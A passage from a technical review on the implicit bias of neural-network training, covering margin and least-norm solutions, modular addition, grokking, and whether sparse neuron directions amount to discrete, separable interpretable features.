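Width can also limit the number of frequencies. If each frequency takes six neurons, a network with 128 neurons has room for only 21 of the 56 frequencies at p = 113.

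Kunin and colleagues analysed gradient flow on the squared loss from very small starting weights. In this regime the loss stays flat while the small neurons align, and it drops sharply whenever some of them become large enough to affect the output. They allowed a more general input, in which the number a is represented by a fixed list of p numbers shifted by a places. The frequencies in this list can have different strengths, and the network learns them one at a time, from strongest to weakest. The analysis simplifies training by having a whole group of neurons take up each frequency at the same moment.

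In the experiment with p = 20 and 18 neurons, the list contained only the frequencies 1, 3 and 5, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned them in that order, and neurons with the same frequency had different phases. The drop in loss is proportional to the square of the strength, so under the theory, learning the first frequency removes 76% of the loss and learning the first two removes 95%. A small neuron's maximum growth rate is proportional to the cube of the strength, so it falls eightfold from each frequency to the next. A run that stopped early would learn the strong frequencies and miss the weak ones.

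With the usual encoding, which has a 1 in position a and zeros elsewhere, all the frequencies are equally strong, and the random starting weights determine which ones grow first. An early lead matters more than in a ReLU network, where a neuron in a better direction eventually overtakes a larger one. In a network of order 3, a small neuron's relative growth rate is proportional to its size, so a neuron in a direction twice as good still falls behind if it is less than half as large. Frequencies that start late can therefore lose their share of the weight permanently, unless the penalty on the weights counteracts this.

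Finally, the margin may not have finished growing. Once a few frequencies classify the inputs correctly, only the slow increase of the margin can bring in the rest. Research on grokking shows that a network can predict well while its features are still far from final. Grokking is the delay between fitting the training data and predicting new data correctly, and modular addition is its standard test case. In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks with 512 neurons on 768 of the 961 inputs for p = 31. They used weight decay and steps of fixed length, however small the gradient.

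Kumar and Sankaranarayanan examined 20 runs between updates 4,500 and 12,000, a window they fixed in advance. Every run classified all the training inputs correctly throughout, and its training loss varied by less than 8%. Meanwhile, accuracy on the 193 held-out inputs rose from zero to between 91.7% and 98.4%. The hidden neurons became useful before the networks' own predictions did. When the researchers fitted new output weights to the training inputs alone, held-out accuracy reached 90% by update 6,500 in every run, while the networks themselves took at least 9,631 updates to reach that level.

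They also measured what share of the variation in the hidden neurons' outputs depends only on the sum a + b. This share rose from about 0.02 to 0.115. In Morwani and colleagues' maximum-margin network it is 0.4, which we can derive from

(cos x + cos y)² = 1 + ½ cos 2x + ½ cos 2y + cos(x + y) + cos(x − y)

The varying terms have squared sizes ¼, ¼, 1 and 1, which add up to 2.5. Only cos(x + y), with squared size 1, depends on x + y, so its share is 1/2.5, or 40%. The two figures come from different activations and training methods, so the gap between them doesn't directly show how far training was from finished. The measure also doesn't count frequencies. But the training loss in the window was still about 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of only 22% for the right answer, so these networks were predicting well long before they reached the large outputs that the margin theorems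 assume.

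## Whether few neurons means discrete and separable features

The results so far are about neuron directions, but interpretability researchers study features. A feature here is a property of the input that a network computes and that affects its output, such as whether a text is in French. Features are discrete if they form a list of isolated items, with no continuum of equally good alternatives between them. They are separable if we can read or change one without reading or changing the others.

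The inference from few neurons to discrete and separable features has four premises:

1. Training brings a network close to a least-norm or maximum-margin solution.
2. Such solutions use few neuron directions.
3. A neuron direction is a feature.
4. Few directions are discrete and separable.

### Does training reach these solutions?

Most interpretability research is on transformers, which differ from the networks in the theorems in their architecture, their optimizer and their stopping point.

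Transformers are not homogeneous. They contain normalization layers, which rescale each activation vector to a standard size. Multiplying all the weights that feed into such a layer by ten does not change its output, so the growth of those weights is unrelated to the margin. Cai and colleagues' extension of the margin theorem to nearly homogeneous networks excludes both normalization and softmax attention.

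Developers usually train transformers with AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. When a weight's gradient is steady, Adam moves the weight by about the learning rate η per step, however small the gradient is. Decay with coefficient λ shrinks a weight θ by ηλθ per step, so the two balance when θ reaches 1/λ, or 10 for λ = 0.1. AdamW therefore tends to limit the size of each weight individually, whereas the variation norm comes from a limit on the sum of squares. A limit on individual weights favours spreading a function over many neurons, as sign descent does.

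According to *Watch Your Step* (2026), Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam favours a large ℓ∞ margin on smooth homogeneous networks if the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), where L is the order of homogeneity. For a two-layer network this means faster than 1/√t, so the result does not cover a constant learning rate. *Watch Your Step* argues that Adam's margin bias depends on the learning-rate schedule, and it cites another 2026 result that a fixed order of minibatches can give Adam a different bias from training on the full dataset.

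The margin theorems also apply only once the network classifies every training example correctly. A language model never does so in pretraining, because training texts often begin with the same words and continue differently, and no network can rank both continuations first.

That leaves weight decay. Its theory does not require a perfect fit, but it describes global minima, and Liang and colleagues write that the question of when training converges to them "remains largely open". Their theorem on noisy SGD is the best evidence for the premise, because it assumes little about the data or the starting weights. Weaker decay allows a steeper function but does not loosen the bound on the number of directions. But the theorem covers only infinitely wide two-layer networks, and there is no comparable result for transformers.

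### Do the solutions have few directions?

At least one least-norm fit to n training points uses at most n distinct neuron directions, and the bound that holds for every such fit grows roughly like nᵈ for neurons with d weights. Because both bounds grow with n, we can't tell from them whether the neurons in a particular fit reflect the function behind the data or only the number of points.

Consider the target ‖x‖, the distance of a point in the plane from the origin. It rises equally fast in every direction, and its natural representation uses every direction equally:

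‖x‖ = ½ ∫ (v·x)₊ dv, over all unit vectors v

The total weight is π. No finite network computes this function exactly, because a finite network is linear between its kinks and ‖x‖ is curved everywhere.

A network without biases needs at least n/4 neurons to fit n points spaced evenly on the unit circle when every target is 1. (With a bias, one constant neuron would fit these points but be wrong at every other distance from the origin.) The kinks of k neurons are lines through the origin, which cut the plane into at most 2k sectors. Within a sector, the output on the circle is a multiple of the cosine of an angle, so it can equal 1 at no more than two points. The k neurons can therefore fit at most 4k such points.

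The dual certificate gives the least norm. By symmetry, we can give every training point the same pᵢ. For even n, a neuron with no training point on its threshold is active on half of the points, and the sum of those points has length 1/sin(π/n). The certificate therefore peaks at n evenly spaced directions, and the least norm is n sin(π/n).

| Training points | Least norm | Fewest neurons in a least-norm fit | Most neurons in a least-norm fit | Angle between candidate directions | Largest error on the circle with the fewest neurons |
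|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.106 | 3 | 12 | 30° | 10% |
| 100 | 3.141 | 25 | 100 | 3.6° | 0.15% |
| 1,000 | 3.1416 | 250 | 1,000 | 0.36° | 0.0015% |

As the sample grows, the norm settles at π, but the number of neurons keeps growing in proportion to the sample size, so the count here depends on the sample. Every fit in the table has finitely many isolated neurons, although the target has no preferred direction.

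If the target is instead a single neuron, (u·x)₊, the least-norm fit to the same 12, 100 or 1,000 points is that neuron each time. To prove this, we write u as a positive combination of the one or two training points nearest to it and use the coefficients as pᵢ. The certificate then reaches 1 only at u. Training on more data can therefore distinguish the two cases, because the number of neurons stays at one for this target and keeps growing for the other.

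The geometry of the data can also keep the number of distinct neurons low. For 100 points in ten dimensions, Liang and colleagues' bound on the number of directions falls from about 3.5 × 10¹³ to 199 if the points lie on a line.

Even when a simple one-direction fit exists, the least-norm solution may be a different one. Ardeshir, Hsu and Sanford (2022), in *Intrinsic dimensionality and generalization properties of the R-norm inductive bias*, studied the parity task from the previous section, where the label is the product of all d inputs (each +1 or −1). The R-norm is the variation norm with free biases and a free linear term.

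Parity depends only on the sum of the inputs, since flipping one input changes the sum by 2 and reverses the label. A zigzag along the direction (1, …, 1) therefore fits all 2ᵈ examples. For d = 100, the sum takes 101 values from −100 to 100. The zigzag has 99 interior kinks, and at each one the slope per unit distance changes by 20, so its norm is 1,980.

Ardeshir and colleagues found a fit with a smaller norm that uses a huge number of directions. For any list w of d signs, they build a narrow bump that equals the label on examples where w·x = 0 and is zero on all other examples. For d = 100, each bump has norm 40. Each example satisfies w·x = 0 for about 8% of the possible lists w, so the average of all the bumps, divided by 0.08, fits every example. The resulting norm is at most about 500, a quarter of the zigzag's.

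The gap in norm widens with d. Any one-direction fit has a norm of at least d^(3/2)/(2√2), even if it is allowed to miss each label by up to ½, while the best fit has a norm of order d. The exact averaged network has exponentially many neurons, but if a small fixed error is allowed, order d^(3/2) neurons are enough for a norm of order d. The one-direction fit needs only order d neurons, but its norm is of order d^(3/2). Minimizing the norm leads to more neurons and more directions than the task requires. Ardeshir and colleagues prove a similar gap for other functions that oscillate along a single direction.

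The many-direction fit is not better at prediction either. If the number of random examples is well below d²/√(log d), then with probability at least ½ every least-norm fit predicts parity hardly better than always answering zero. Other methods can identify the function exactly from about d examples. The least-norm fits do learn parity once they have on the order of d³ examples.

### Is a neuron direction a feature?

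In the two-point example with equal labels, the least-norm network has a single neuron along (1, 1). Suppose the first coordinate indicates that an email contains a link to a fake bank, and the second that it carries an infected attachment. Both kinds of email are labeled "dangerous". The neuron responds equally to both, so its output can't be used to tell which property was present. If one label changes, the least-norm network has a neuron for each property. The number of neurons depends on which distinctions are needed to fit the labels, so one neuron can respond to several unrelated properties of the input.

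Interpretability researchers use the term superposition for a different kind of mixing, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then recover it. When each feature was rarely present, the networks stored more features than dimensions, for example five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon. Both superposition and the email example involve fewer neurons than features, but a network can recover features in superposition, with some interference, whereas the merged neuron in the email example has lost the difference between its two inputs.

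Neuron directions also depend on the units of the inputs. In Liang and colleagues' analysis of two opposite inputs with equal targets, the learned function can have kinks only if the inputs are at least 1 from the origin. Suppose the inputs are positions half a metre to either side of the origin. In metres, they are ±0.5 and the function is linear. In centimetres, they are ±50 and the function can have kinks at ±0.02 cm. The units matter because the bias has a constant input of 1, which does not scale with the other inputs.

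A simple property of the input may also be impossible to represent exactly with finitely many neurons. Liang and colleagues mention the two-input function max(0, u, v). It has only three linear pieces, but no finite two-layer ReLU network computes it exactly, because its folds, like those of the pyramid mentioned earlier, do not run along whole lines.

Modular addition is the best case for treating each neuron as a feature, because each neuron of a maximum-margin network has a single frequency. But it takes six or eight neurons with the same frequency to cancel the unwanted waves and leave a wave in a + b, so the feature that the task requires belongs to the group. We can find such a group by sorting the neurons by frequency, but not by counting directions.

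### Are few directions discrete and separable?

When a network has one output, ReLU neurons and penalized biases, the neurons in a least-norm solution come from a finite list of isolated directions. Without these conditions, the possible neurons can form continuous families. For example, kinks can slide when biases are not penalized, squared ReLU neurons can lie along arcs of directions, and phases can vary continuously in modular addition.

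Even when the candidates are isolated, more than one choice among them can be possible. The three-neuron fit to the twelve points on the circle has its neurons 120° apart. Rotating it by 30°, 60° or 90° gives three more networks with the same norm and the same training outputs, and no two of the four networks share a neuron direction. Two researchers who each trained a network to a perfect least-norm solution could therefore find completely different neurons.

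The neurons may not be separable even when the list of them is unique. When a right-facing and a left-facing neuron share a kink, as in the exact solutions for one-dimensional data, we cannot tell from the bend in the graph how much each contributes.

Del Grande and colleagues show that we can determine each neuron's contribution from the training outputs if the neurons' responses to the training points are linearly independent. This holds, for example, if every neuron has a training point at which it is on and all the others are off, because the network's output at that point comes from that neuron alone. Del Grande and colleagues also give a more general test based on a table of zeros and ones that records which neurons are on for which points. They caution that their conditions are probably stricter than necessary.

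Their uniqueness and stability theorems, which are the strongest argument against the view that the neurons are arbitrary, also require this independence. However, the twelve-point example shows that the theorems' conditions can fail on perfectly regular data.

Liang and colleagues prove without such conditions that no two remaining neurons are on for exactly the same training points. But these sets of points can overlap heavily. In the 25-neuron fit to 100 points on the circle, each neuron is on for 50 points, and neighbouring neurons share 46 of them. Changing one neuron's coefficient changes the output on half of the data, and the output at most of those points comes from more than one neuron.

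### Several outputs

Most networks have many outputs, and every hidden layer of a deep network passes many values to the next. *Variation Spaces for Multi-Output Neural Networks* (Shenouda, Parhi and colleagues, 2023) extends the variation norm to this case. Each neuron j has a vector vⱼ of output weights, one for each output, and weight decay amounts to a penalty on Σⱼ ‖vⱼ‖ ‖wⱼ‖.

This penalty encourages outputs to share neurons. Suppose that 100 outputs all need the same unit-length neuron with coefficient 1. One shared neuron has an output vector of length √100 = 10, whereas 100 separate copies have output vectors whose lengths add up to 100. Shenouda and colleagues consider sharing an advantage because the network learns features that are useful for several tasks. But sharing also makes the features less separable, because changing a shared neuron changes every output that uses it.

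They also prove that some least-norm solution has at most N² neurons for N training points, whatever the number of inputs and outputs. For 60,000 training points the bound is 3.6 billion. As with one output, the theorem does not cover every least-norm solution, and the difference between what holds for some solution and what holds for all is larger with two outputs.

Adding a second output to the two-point example shows why. The targets are (1, 1) for the input (1, 0) and (1, 0) for the input (0, 1), so the first output detects either input and the second detects only (1, 0). The least total weight that fits these targets is √5 ≈ 2.24. The table shows two networks that attain it, with each neuron's direction given as an angle from (1, 0).

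| Network | Neuron directions | Output weights of each neuron | Outputs at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0° and 63.4° | (0.5, 1) and (1.12, 0) | (0.5, 1) |
| D | 18.4° and 90° | (1.05, 1.05) and (0.67, −0.33) | (0.67, 0.67) |

We can move gradually from C to D by turning the first neuron from 0° to 18.4° and the second from 63.4° to 90°, while adjusting the output weights to keep the training outputs and the total weight the same. The neurons therefore belong to a continuum, and their roles change along it. In C, the second neuron contributes only to the first output, and in D it also lowers the second output.

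The cause is the certificate. With one output, it can peak at most once in each region. With two outputs, it is a vector whose length can be 1 throughout a region. In this example its length is 1 for every direction in the positive quadrant, so there are also least-norm networks that spread their weight over infinitely many directions. The theorem that every least-norm solution has finitely many neurons therefore does not hold for two outputs.

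Other targets give discrete neurons. If each output detects a different one of the two inputs, with targets (1, 0) and (0, 1), the only least-norm network has one neuron along each input, each feeding one output. So whether the neurons are discrete and separable depends on how the outputs overlap.

Shenouda and colleagues also use their theory to compress trained networks. They show that a layer can have far fewer neurons than there are training points and still be optimal if the data representations at that layer have low rank. Their method narrows a layer while preserving the learned representations, the fit to the data and the weight-decay objective. A wide layer and a narrow one can therefore achieve the same objective value, so the objective alone does not determine the number of neurons.

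### Deeper networks

The bounds get much weaker with depth. In *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, Nakhleh and Nowak (2026) define a norm, layer by layer, for networks with L − 1 hidden layers. Each neuron's input is a weighted sum of functions from the layer below, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. They prove that, for N training points, some least-norm solution has at most N^(L−ℓ) neurons in hidden layer ℓ. With 1,000 training points and three hidden layers, this allows a billion neurons in the first hidden layer, a million in the second and 1,000 in the third.

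They also explain why their norm need not switch off whole neurons. If two neurons in the second hidden layer each need one input from the first, they can take it from the same first-layer neuron or from two different ones.

| | Both read the same neuron | Each reads its own neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum of absolute input weights, which the deep norm limits | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the lengths of the first-layer neurons' output vectors | 1.41 | 2 |

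The deep norm makes each neuron's incoming weights sparse but does not favour using fewer neurons in the layer below. Penalties like the one in the last row do, and Nakhleh and Nowak note that earlier deep theories with such penalties have smaller width bounds. It is not known whether their own bound can be improved.

Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of squared weights. Nakhleh and Nowak report a 2026 proof by Ongie and Parhi that, for networks with more than two layers, the smallest such sum needed to compute a function is a quasi-norm but not a norm. The average of two functions can then require a larger sum than either function does. The argument that a dual certificate proves optimality relies on convexity, so neither it nor the finiteness proofs that depend on it apply to deep networks trained with weight decay.

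### Positions in interpretability research

Liang and colleagues use "learned features" to mean the directions the weights collapse onto, which is accurate if a feature means a direction of input weights. Nakhleh and Nowak (2025) list interpretability among the reasons for wanting networks with few non-zero weights. Neither paper tests whether a person could understand the resulting neurons.

Research on sparse autoencoders relies more directly on discreteness, because an autoencoder describes a network's activity with a finite list of directions, called a dictionary, only a few of which are active at any time. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues did not assume that neurons are features. They broke down a layer of 512 neurons in a small transformer into more than 4,000 features, many of which they could describe in words. Larger dictionaries split some features into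 several more specific ones, so the number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary, much as the number of neurons in the ‖x‖ example depends on the size of the sample.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* objects that such a list is not unique, which is the same kind of problem as the four equally good fits to twelve points. Engels and colleagues (2024) dispute that every feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, they found that language models represent days and months as points on circles. When they intervened on these circles, the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly. A circle takes two dimensions, and reading only one of them confuses some days with others. The circle as a whole may still be separable from the model's other features.
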